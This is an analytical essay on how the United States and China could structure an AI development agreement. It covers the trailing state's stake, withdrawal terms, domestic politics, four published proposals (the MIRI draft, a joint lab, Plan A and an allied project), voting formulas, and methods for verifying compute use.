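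Some proposals would use hardware to give the parties to an agreement leverage over one another. Finke describes a scheme in which the members hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can stop development by withholding its key. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* distinguishes chips that enforce one set of rules on every user from chips that named parties can restrict or shut down at will. The second design would let China punish an American breach, but China could also use it without one. A country that makes its own chips could stop building in these controls, so Aarne and Petrie expect governments to keep renegotiating which chips need them.

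An asset can also stop providing leverage. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that sums that look large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. American companies might find substitutes for rare earths, or China might learn to make the chips it now buys. The trailing state needs an asset that at least keeps its value to the leader as the leader grows, and such assets are rare.

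A fourth remedy is to keep the gap fixed during a pause. If neither state gains on the other, neither becomes more tempted to leave. A common cap on training compute does not achieve this. Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving models under such a cap, and nothing ensures that the two countries would improve at the same rate. Aarne and Petrie argue that algorithmic progress usually helps whoever has the most compute, so the leader should stay ahead. But that advantage shrinks if both countries' training runs are capped at the same size. Preserving the gap might require a lower cap for China, and the treaty would then formally keep China behind.

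The parties would also have to agree on how large the gap is, which could be difficult, since DeepSeek's and the US government's estimates of the gap for a single model have differed by six months. Even if they agreed, China would want compensation for staying behind, and if it came in later years, China would again have to trust an American promise.

The last remedy is to punish a state that leaves. *Who's Driving?* (2025) presents a model in which cooperation on AGI can last if members can check compliance, apply sanctions that increase with the offence and control who may enter. It also argues that shared safety work becomes more valuable as more countries join, so a state that left would lose those benefits as well as its reputation. These losses would be most likely to deter a state when it had only a modest gain to make by leaving. China might stay to keep its access to foreign chips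 if it still relied on them, but it would have less to lose once it was self-sufficient.

Penalties deter a state less when it could gain dominance by leaving the agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that no realistic commitment can change how states rank the outcomes when their survival is at stake. *Demonstrating Restraint* reaches a similar conclusion about public promises. For such a promise to be believable, the United States would have to lose more by breaking it than even an aggressive government hoped to gain from its advantage. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and left the country better off. Foreign governments could punish the United States only if they still had the power to do so.

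None of the five remedies is enough in every case, but they fail at different times, which is a reason to combine them. For example, deposited money could cover the first years while chips arrived in batches. Even combined, the remedies would be weakest shortly before a decisive breakthrough.

### How an agreement ends

The rules for leaving and ending an agreement determine how long a stake can last. Finke studied these rules for an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap training compute. The earlier treaties he examined, on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, mainly set out how a dissatisfied member could withdraw. None gave conditions for ending its limits altogether. Finke wants the parties to think before they sign about "relaxation conditions", his term for tests for raising the cap.

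He judges the possible conditions by four standards: whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. He gives the most weight to the first, assuming the United States stays about seven months ahead. If the lead were larger and the leading state cared most about reducing risk, tracking the danger could count for even more, and precedent and ease of checking for less. A leader that cared more about winning would have other priorities, so the terms depend on more than the size of the gap.

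The choice of what to limit affects how hard it is to decide when the limit should end. Officials can measure compute, but it is only a proxy for danger, so someone has to decide later when a higher cap is safe. A limit on capabilities would address the danger itself, for example by banning AI that can copy itself without help or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level, so governments might never need to relax it. But nobody has defined these limits in a way that a determined developer could not get around, and governments may disagree about which abilities are too profitable to give up. Finke prefers the compute cap for now. A capability limit would also leave China room to catch up, which would add to the American fear that China will leave the agreement once it does.

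A fixed end date is simple and has good precedents, but developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand. Companies would also know when to lobby. A council of experts could instead decide when to end the agreement based on progress in safety research, although a government might not accept a decision it disagreed with. The agreement could also end once a global AI project is created. Finke warns that if this condition required a particular state to join the project, that state could keep the limits in force by staying out.

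Finke's recommendation combines several of these. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. A member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke based the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because he mainly wants members to be able to respond if an outsider starts catching up. The period is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

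These terms make signing easier because either government can leave if its view of the risks changes. They are less reassuring to a trailing state that worries about what happens after five years. The United States could end the agreement by refusing both the new conditions and an extension, so a stake that depended on the treaty would be secure for five years at most. The four-month notice period is also shorter than the seven-month lead that Finke assumes, so China could not expect to catch up between the United States giving notice and leaving. The United States would be safer if China gave notice, but only if China had not already caught up under the cap.

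A longer term would protect the stake better but make each government more reluctant to sign. Parts of the stake could instead outlast the treaty. For instance, payments already on deposit could continue, and inspectors could keep their access for a year after a country withdraws. China might accept a short agreement on those terms, and the United States would know in advance the most it could lose.

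### Elections and one-party rule

A government may also break a promise because new leaders have come to power. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the type shift problem. A gesture that requires sacrifice may prove that today's American leaders have no wish to crush China, but it is little evidence of what their successors will want. The same leaders might also change their minds once they could dominate other countries. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a five-year agreement signed in 2027 would have to survive at least one change of president and two congressional elections.

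American law would only partly protect a promise to share later. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but a successor can usually drop one without asking the Senate. Ratification would show Beijing that the deal had support in both parties, but it would not stop a president from withdrawing, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. If China's share of the income came out of the federal budget, a later Congress could also refuse to pay it. Powell mentions one Congress's inability to bind another as a cause of commitment problems.

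Leaders may even reject a deal that would benefit their country, because it would make them more likely to lose office. Powell models this with a governing faction that keeps most of the gains while in power. Suppose a deal is worth 50 to the country and confrontation is worth 45. The governing party gets 80 per cent of the benefit if it stays in office and 20 per cent if it loses. If the deal leaves it with a 40 per cent chance of staying, the deal is worth 22 to the party. If confrontation raises that chance to 60 per cent, confrontation is worth 25.2, and the party chooses it. In such a case, making the terms harder for opponents to attack in a campaign may do more to save the agreement than making them better for the country.

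China's leaders do not face competitive elections, and since 2018 the constitution has not limited how many terms a president may serve. An opposition victory is therefore less likely to end a Chinese promise. But no independent court, legislature or regulator can make the leadership keep its word, and a domestic critic would struggle to publish evidence of a breach. In 2020 regulators halted the stock-market launch of the financial company Ant Group less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. Beijing can evidently restrain a powerful company quickly. That power would let it enforce an AI agreement strictly, but it could also stop enforcing the agreement whenever it chose.

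Local officials might undermine even a sincere promise from Beijing. Under the 2013–2017 national plan against air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, and the central government had to send its own inspection teams. Local officials could similarly protect an AI laboratory that brought investment and prestige to their province. If the laboratory then broke the cap, Washington might be unable to tell whether Beijing had ordered the breach or not known about it, and Beijing would have trouble proving its innocence. Sending central inspectors to the laboratories, accompanied by foreign inspectors, would reduce that risk more than creating a new regulator that depended on local reports.

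## What the stake could consist of

Four published designs differ widely in how much China's stake would depend on promises that a government has to keep later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would halt the most advanced AI development and have the United States and China run the halt together. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries build the best models jointly. "AI 2040: Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would slow development and let other countries catch up. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a project run by the United States and its allies that would exclude China but might still share some information or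 benefits with outsiders.

| Question | MIRI's Executive Council | Joint laboratory | Plan A | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does China receive? | A veto and a right to inspect | Its own version of the best model and half the compute for running it | Published research and time to catch up | Safety information, perhaps other benefits |
| When? | When the full agreement takes effect | With each new model | Gradually, from the start | When the members choose |
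| What does China give up? | Large training runs and much AI research | State funding and top researchers for its own projects | Research secrets and new open-weight models | Nothing formally, but it stays cut off from the best chips |
| Who can block a decision? | Either power | Not specified | Nobody formally | The United States |
| What does the United States keep? | Its existing models and larger stock of chips | Its own version and the other half of the compute | Its advantage in chips from before the deal | Its lead and control of the project |

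### A veto for each power

The MIRI draft puts the agreement under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy and the budget, and appoints the head of a technical body that organises inspections and updates the rules. The Council can act only if all its members agree, and any member can veto the technical body's decisions. China would therefore have the same voting power as the United States, however far behind its laboratories were.

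That power would extend to individual companies' training runs. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre, and either may refuse. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-3, released in 2020, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American company from training a model with as much compute as GPT-3, and nobody could train one with as much as GPT-4.

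When the two governments disagree, the existing rules stay in force, so either can block the other from raising or lowering the limit. According to an estimate cited in the draft, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had required 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start, more than GPT-4 used. The head of the technical body can lower the limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Either government could therefore let the halt weaken by refusing to lower the limit. To prevent this, MIRI would also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, so the strength of the halt depends heavily on whether that ban works.

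The need for consensus also lets a government suspected of cheating veto an inspection of its own territory. The Council can order a challenge inspection, which gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only by unanimous vote. Taking away the suspected government's vote would not help much, because on a council of two the accuser would then decide alone. The draft instead lets any party act on its own credible evidence, so China's veto would not protect it. The other party could start with sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or a military strike against the data centres involved.

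The United States would keep much of its lead at first under MIRI's plan, although MIRI lists losing that lead among the plan's drawbacks. Both countries could keep using their existing models without having to share them, and China could not train anything as large as the best American models. The research ban also covers faster or more efficient AI chips, so Huawei could not lawfully catch up with Nvidia by designing better ones. The plan would thus prevent the United States from extending its lead while removing most of China's chances to close it.

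China would also have to wait for its veto. MIRI sketches a hypothetical path that begins with a joint declaration, continues with confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and introduces the Council only in the fourth stage. Before then, China would disclose information about its systems without getting a vote on American ones.

Other states could join the Council later, and MIRI expects that those with particular power or leverage over AI may do so. Both founding members would have to agree, since amendments to the governance structure require consensus on the Council. Each new member would also get a veto, so MIRI wants to keep the number small. If every member had an independent one-in-ten chance of objecting to a proposal, a council of two would block 19 per cent of proposals and a council of five 41 per cent.

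The withdrawal terms are much stricter than Finke's four months' notice. The agreement has no end date. A state may leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must transfer its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment to approved control outside its territory, or permanently disable them. The rule covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

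If both governments obeyed these terms, neither could use the agreement to prepare for a race and then leave. But the United States has more chips to lose, and a president who wanted to withdraw would have to dismantle much of the American AI industry. Senators would know that before they voted on the treaty. A nuclear power might also leave and keep its chips. MIRI acknowledges that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions rather than give up its weapons programme. MIRI also mentions switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's chips, but does not include them in its draft.

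### A laboratory with two owners

Goldstein and Salib reject a halt because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up its civilian uses, which they expect to matter more than the military ones. By contrast, a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or schools. Instead of a halt, Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to stay level.

The simplest arrangement would be for each country to give the other a copy of its best model. But neither government could be sure that it had received the best one, because either could train a stronger model in secret. A joint laboratory is meant to solve this problem. If its models are always the best in the world, each government knows that it is at the frontier, whatever the other has hidden.

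The laboratory would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and offer the highest pay in the field. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it until it had the world's largest stock of compute. It would tailor the American and Chinese versions of its model to each country's political context and values, and each government would get roughly half of the compute for running them.

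An equal split would take almost half of the United States' inference compute if the ten-to-one estimate of its advantage in total compute also applies to inference. The United States would go from 10 units to 5.5, and China from 1 to 5.5. The example based on Roussel and colleagues' model illustrates how Washington might see this. With a gap of 0.2 and the cost of catastrophe, *C*, at 1, sharing the prize equally would raise the trailing state's payoff from 0.306 to 0.5, but the leading state's only from 0.497 to 0.5. The leading state could get 0.596 by racing while the other held back, so it would keep to an equal split only if *C* were at least 1.75. Washington would more readily accept a smaller share for China, but that would leave China exposed to the domination that the equal split is supposed to prevent.

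Whether the laboratory could stay ahead of secret national projects depends mostly on how much compute the United States contributes. Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute for training and China has 1, all of which it puts into the laboratory. The laboratory would be larger than any secret American project only if the United States contributed more than 4.5 units. If it contributed 4, for example, the laboratory would have 5 and a secret American project could have 6. China could not build a project larger than the laboratory from its own chips, so Beijing would have more need than Washington to check where the other side's chips were.

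Belfield argues that as investment in a joint project grows, a member is less likely to be able to hide another project of similar size. He estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need about five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips.

But a secret project might not need to be that large, because it could start from the laboratory's own work. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between American and Chinese researchers because they would help keep the two countries level. The same researchers could take what they learned to a secret project at home, where their government would already have a copy of the latest model. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one participant suggested stationing Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories, and American ones in Chinese laboratories. Another replied that if someone then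 discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it and could use it in secret. The laboratory could probably stay ahead for as long as progress required enormous data centres, provided someone monitored the chips outside it. Its lead would no longer be guaranteed after a breakthrough that needed few chips.

The joint laboratory would have to outdo companies working in the open as well as hidden projects. Unless Washington diverted much of the largest American technology companies' AI spending, or the chips that money buys, one of those companies could build a better model than the laboratory's, and China would have no right to it.

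Goldstein and Salib do not say who would decide what the laboratory trains or when a model is safe to release. Two equal owners could easily deadlock. A deadlock on MIRI's Council leaves the halt in place, but in a laboratory it would delay new models while outside projects continued. The owners would need a neutral chair or some other way to break a tie, and each would worry that the chair favoured the other.

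Belfield calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". He thinks frontier AI has much greater military importance than projects on which rivals have worked together, such as the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. He also thinks the risk of espionage and theft would be too high. That risk matters less if the aim is for both countries to have the same model, since China would not need to steal a model it already owned. But Chinese staff inside an American company could still learn other things, including how it protects its other systems.

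### A slowdown that lets China catch up

Plan A, a story by Daniel Kokotajlo's team, describes what the team thinks governments should do. In it, an American president proposes a joint regime to China in the late 2020s. Kokotajlo explains the plan's principles in a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two countries would ban the rapid progress that could follow once AI systems automated AI research. Developers would publish nearly everything about how they train models. Companies in several countries would be allowed to reach the frontier, and governments would be able to reverse the growth in compute if the deal broke down.

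The scenario gives China a reason to agree. In a passage quoted in the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the United States has a significant lead in 2029 and enough extra compute to increase it, and falling behind becomes "scarier" as AI becomes more powerful. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says more bluntly that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be in its favour. Alexander contributed some of the writing to Plan A but was speaking for himself.

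China would get the tie mainly through published research. Its companies could read how American companies designed and trained their models and which safety techniques they used. They would still have to train their own models, because the plan bans new advanced open-weight releases. The two governments would raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate and the same time, until the planned pause in the mid-2030s. Each would still regulate its own companies, so China would keep more control over its industry than under the MIRI draft, where American inspectors could refuse to approve a Chinese training run.

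In return, China would have to open its laboratories' research to the world and accept that its new data centres might be destroyed. Either government could destroy the compute the other had built since the deal, because the chips would contain switches or the data centres would stand in a third country. In the scenario, American companies build theirs in Mongolia and Chinese companies build theirs in Canada. This arrangement, called mutually assured compute destruction, is intended to return both countries to roughly where they were before the deal.

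If the agreement collapsed, the United States would still have more of the older chips, but nobody could unpublish several years of research. China would be behind in hardware but roughly level in methods, which is better than where it started. Most of its stake would therefore survive an American breach. For the same reason, an American official might see publishing the research as a concession that the United States could never take back.

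In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the newsletter writer Dave Friedman argues that the bargain is unworkable because the concessions that would attract Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse: access to algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. He thinks Beijing would regard a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment, and that better monitoring cannot help if no division of the benefits is acceptable to both sides.

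In the earlier example, a small payment to the trailing state could make a pause acceptable to both states once *C* passed about 0.5. But Plan A ends near parity, and if the United States values that like an equal split of the prize, it would have to put *C* at about 1.75 to accept the plan. Friedman's objection is therefore more persuasive against Plan A than against agreements in general. He also doubts that fear would be enough, because Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in a shared regime.

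*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the separate problem that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning after release. American regulators think this is dangerous, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries. More generally, a practice is banned in the scenario when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers it unsafe.

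The essay objects that countries usually sign agreements to replace this kind of contest with rules, as World Trade Organization members did when they set up a way to settle trade disputes. Without rules, China's only formal power over an American decision would be to destroy American data centres and lose its own. China might hesitate to use that power even when it had good reason to, or might use it for other reasons, for instance if its economy came to depend less on AI chips than the American one. Experts could also disagree for months about whether a new training method was dangerous, whereas a missile launch shows up on radar.

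A member of the scenario team replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. The reply also argued that open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. That may be true of the outcome, but it does not answer the essay's point that governments would be reluctant to sign. A government deciding whether to expose its economy to its main rival would want to know how disputes would be handled before anyone carried out that threat.

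The essay also doubts that China would think it needed a deal, and lists industries in which China already leads, including batteries and industrial robots. The author replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want an agreement but the United States would have more. This means that one of the two should always be interested, but it does not show that both would be interested at once, as an agreement requires.

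Its last objection is that governments could technically read most of what people did with AI, because the plan reserves computing power equal to only 100,000 H100 chips worldwide for consumer services guaranteed to keep no records. The author answered that the alternatives would be worse for privacy, and that Plan A would still work reasonably well if it allowed much more private use and dropped the ban on open-weight models. Dropping the ban could matter to Beijing, because nearly all of China's leading models are open-weight.

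According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects that slowing American AI development would also slow China's, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. China would then get relief from the race, which is part of its stake, before it had promised anything. The United States would have less to offer, though it could threaten to speed up again.

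### Votes in proportion to contributions

Belfield would give China much less. In his main proposal, the United States and its allies pool money, chips and researchers in a project with private companies. He models it on the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which partner countries had different levels of access depending partly on what they paid. China would receive edited versions of risk assessments and test results, and might be able to inspect the project to confirm that it posed no threat. It would have no vote and would stay subject to export controls. The United States would give up little under this arrangement, but China would have little reason to stop racing. Belfield himself expects that China could feel threatened.

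Belfield considers three voting systems for a body made up of the United States and its allies. Members could decide by consensus, by a simple majority with one vote per state, or as in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which gives every member some basic votes and adds more according to its financial contribution. He thinks it more likely that the United States would make decisions itself after consulting the others, because any of these systems could lead to deadlock or leave it outvoted. The same choices would arise in a body that included China.

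One of his comparisons is Intelsat, which the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. An American company, Comsat, began with 61 per cent of the investment and the votes. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, each member's share of the investment and votes was based on its use of the satellites. No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board, and the other members shared any excess equally. An important decision needed the support of either at least four members with two thirds of the votes or all but three members, whatever their share. The United States remained the most powerful member but could no longer block a decision alone when nearly all the others supported it.

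Suppose a body for AI has ten members. The United States contributes 50 per cent of the resources, China 10 per cent and eight other countries 5 per cent each. The rules would then give China very different powers to block a decision:

| To pass, a decision needs | China can block it with | The United States can block it |
|---|---|---|
| The consent of every member | Nobody else | Alone |
| More than half the members, with equal votes | Four others | With four others |
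| More than half the votes, counted by contribution | All eight others | Alone |
| 85% of the votes, counted by contribution | Two others | Alone |
| A double majority: more than half the members and more than half the contributions | Four others | Alone |
| Intelsat's majority | Four others | With three others |

A double majority gives China no more blocking power than equal votes do, but Washington might accept it more readily because it protects the United States from being outvoted. China would need reliable partners to block a decision. The 85 per cent rule resembles the one the IMF uses for its most important decisions. The United States can block those alone with about 16.5 per cent of the votes, but China's share of about 6 per cent is too small to do so.

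China's power under contribution-based voting would grow as it caught up. If its share in the example rose from 10 to 20 per cent, it could block decisions alone under the 85 per cent rule. This system suits a trailing state that expects to grow, but gives it the least power at the start, when it is deciding whether to join. China's share would also be larger if contributions included electricity or factory output, not only advanced chips.

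The list of members can matter as much as the voting formula. Many of the countries that hold key parts of the chip supply chain, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, are American allies. If these countries made up most of the body, China would want decisions to require consensus. In a body open to every country, China might find enough support among developing countries to prefer equal votes.

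Intelsat also shows that a rival power may decline a minority share. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, which gave each member one vote. China joined Intelsat in 1977, but it was then a modest customer for satellite services. In AI it is the second-largest producer, so its position is closer to that of the Soviet Union.

A country can also receive benefits without joining the body that makes the decisions. Belfield suggests an international agency that would both set safety standards and spread the benefits of AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. China could belong to the agency while remaining outside the allied project. In 2025 researchers at GovAI, a British institute that studies AI governance, compared three things such a scheme could share: inputs such as compute, access to finished AI systems, and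 part of the income. Inputs give the recipient the most independence but can spread dangerous capabilities, so income is the safest thing for the United States to offer China. Beijing would probably prefer chips, but without a vote it could not prevent the others from cutting off either the chips or the income.

### What other countries would get

Under the MIRI draft, most countries would accept the same limits as the United States and China without the same rights. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council could ignore them. A French company that wanted to train a model the size of GPT-3 would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The technical body would also have to pass everything it learned to both governments, so Japan would in effect be reporting on its data centres to Beijing. Countries that refused to join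 could not obtain AI chips and might face sanctions or, in extreme cases, attack.

The main compensation for other countries would be protection from a catastrophe that they could not prevent by themselves. This is a real benefit if the danger is as great as MIRI believes. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would see the agreement as two powers closing an industry to everyone else.

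Plan A offers other countries more. In Alexander's summary, they follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth, and take part as observers who hardly vote. He adds that their participation is not strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI by itself. Friedman disagrees, pointing out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control parts of the supply chain. He expects them to bargain over access, exemptions and security guarantees. Canada and Mongolia would also want a say in whether they host data centres that a foreign power is entitled to destroy.

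If third countries had real votes, one of them could cast the deciding vote, and the critical essay on Plan A asks whether the United States or China would accept that. It expects China in particular to object, since democracies might outvote China.

Taiwan is the hardest case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing claims it as part of China. MIRI's solution follows nuclear practice. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could bring Taiwan's chip factories under the AI agreement's rules without settling its political status. But a Council on which Beijing had a veto and Taiwan had no seat would decide how the rules applied to Taiwan's most important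 industry.

American allies might try to avoid this position by building their own AI project. Belfield describes one that would combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers it a poor second choice for them, partly because the East Asian members depend on the United States for their defence. Threatening to build it could still win the allies better terms in an American project, which would be slower without their resources. They would have the same leverage over an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Poorer countries without chips, researchers or cheap power would have much less leverage, and would depend on the two powers choosing to share.

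## How each side could check the other

A veto or a half share in a laboratory is worth little to either power if the other can secretly train a forbidden model. In the trust dilemma described at the start, mutual restraint depended on *p*, each side's confidence that the other was holding back, and verification is the main way to raise *p*. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* predicts that the rules the United States and China propose will depend largely on whether each can verify the other's compliance.

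*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, divides verification into two tasks. A state has to show that the AI work it declares follows the rules, and that it does no large-scale work it has not declared. In practice, the other side needs to know how many advanced chips exist, where they are, what they are used for and whether any are hidden. The paper considers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which excludes most small companies and universities.

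### Following chips from the factory

Chips are easiest to count where they are made. Fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced ones, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart. If inspectors recorded every chip that left those factories, and owners reported each sale or move to a central register, both governments would know how many new chips existed and who was responsible for them. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking at the time, but thought governments could set up such a register within a year.

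A new register would miss chips already sold, which Scher and Thiergart put in the millions in 2024. Investigators would have to trace those chips through sales records and owners' declarations. Without inspectors on Chinese production lines, American officials could only estimate how many Ascend chips Huawei made.

### Visiting declared sites

Inspectors could start checking data centres using equipment that already exists. Each government would declare the sites that house AI chips. Inspectors would then check a random sample of the chips and install cameras to record any later removal.

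Random samples are good at revealing large discrepancies. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips and 100 of them are missing. Inspectors who look for 300 of the declared chips, chosen at random, have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only ten are missing, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

The main obstacle to inspections is political, because each government has to admit foreigners to buildings full of trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart advise both countries to keep AI chips away from military bases and other kinds of computing, so that inspectors have less reason to see anything sensitive. They also note that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. But inspectors learn nothing about undeclared sites by visiting declared ones, and they can't tell what chips are used for by counting them.

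Chips might eventually report their own location. A trusted server would send the chip a message, the chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and the delay would show the farthest away it could be. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, already contain a suitable key. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect the key from a well-funded government, and in 2024 they expected secure versions to take at least two more years.

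### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites can observe a data centre without its owner's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several independent methods, because company publications alone are not reliable enough. Civilian researchers already use such images. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment. Epoch AI put its power use at 691 megawatts. In a country that publishes fewer permits, analysts would have less information to compare with the images.

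Electricity use is a good clue only to the largest AI sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about six megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, but roughly 500 data centres worldwide can draw more than ten megawatts, and most data-centre power is used for work other than AI. Scher and Thiergart think a search might find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. Chips also do more work per watt each year, and at the 1.6-fold annual improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite, a job that needs six megawatts today would need about 1.5 in three years. They therefore put more weight on tracking chips from the factory than on searching for buildings.

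Intelligence agencies would continue their own search with informants, intercepted communications and hacking. Baker and colleagues count this as a separate layer of verification because a government can do it without the other's consent. But the results are harder for third parties to confirm, which matters if an accusation is to justify sanctions.

### Staff who report a breach

A hidden project would need staff, any of whom might reveal it. Scher and Thiergart propose offering asylum to people who report a breach and giving them reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance. International inspectors could also interview AI researchers on neutral ground. Governments could introduce both measures in less than a year without new technology. These measures could reveal almost any kind of breach, including violations of safety commitments that are too vague to check by machine.

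The reliability of whistleblowers is much harder to estimate. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people, and each independently has a one per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 87 per cent. If each person's chance is only 0.1 per cent, it falls to 18 per cent. The lower figure might be closer to the truth for a small military project, because a government would choose its staff for loyalty. Baker and colleagues also note reports that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers, so the United States could not assume that its own staff would speak freely.

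### Checking what the chips do

Most of the proposed limits apply to particular uses of chips, such as large training runs. One way to check them is compute accounting, in which the operator records every job and the inspector confirms that the recorded jobs account for nearly all of the chips' available time.

A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the operator can account for all but 100,000 of them. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40 per cent of that in training, so the missing chip-hours could supply about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is well below the MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴, but above the level at which a developer would need approval. Seven such months would add up to the banned amount. The accounts therefore have to be accurate to within about one per cent, and inspectors have to keep a running total of the missing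 chip-hours.

Inspectors could check that the records are true by re-running a random selection of the recorded jobs and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the code or data. Nobody has built one, and Scher and Thiergart think it might take years of collaboration. Until then, inspectors could read the code on site, but this would reveal much more.

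Power meters and other sensors could support the accounts, since training and running a model tend to use chips differently. In published experiments, software has used such signals to tell jobs apart, but nobody was trying to mislead it. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic if inspectors first see the code for each common type of job and record its normal readings.

Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips must exchange enormous amounts of data to train a large model, but very little to answer questions in text. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes one byte, sending a full update through a link of ten megabytes a second takes about 28 hours. The same link could carry text for a great many users at once. Scher and Thiergart think operators could install such limits with minor changes to existing equipment. The limits would become less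 effective if developers learned to train large models with less communication between chips.

Checking an agreement on common safety rules would require other evidence. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists test results, safety measures and how a model is used after release among the claims a party might want to confirm. A secure part of a chip could verify that the model a company released is the one inspectors tested, by comparing the two models' digital fingerprints. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that this capability was one to four years away. A match would not prove that the tests were good enough to find a dangerous ability.

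How a model is used after release is harder to check because inspectors need to know about every copy. They may be able to do this if the parameters never leave a few guarded data centres, but not for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Devices in and beside the chips

Several of these checks would be less intrusive if the hardware performed them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and sealing both in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, confirm that they match the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip connects to.

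The two governments would first have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie note speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and Beijing already suspected that American testing of H200 chips could be a cover for tampering. An open design that engineers from both countries had justified line by line would reduce that fear. Alternatively, each side could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every chip would contain both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each government would then have to trust only its own processor and the enclosure protecting the comparison. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one country's enclosure inside the other's.

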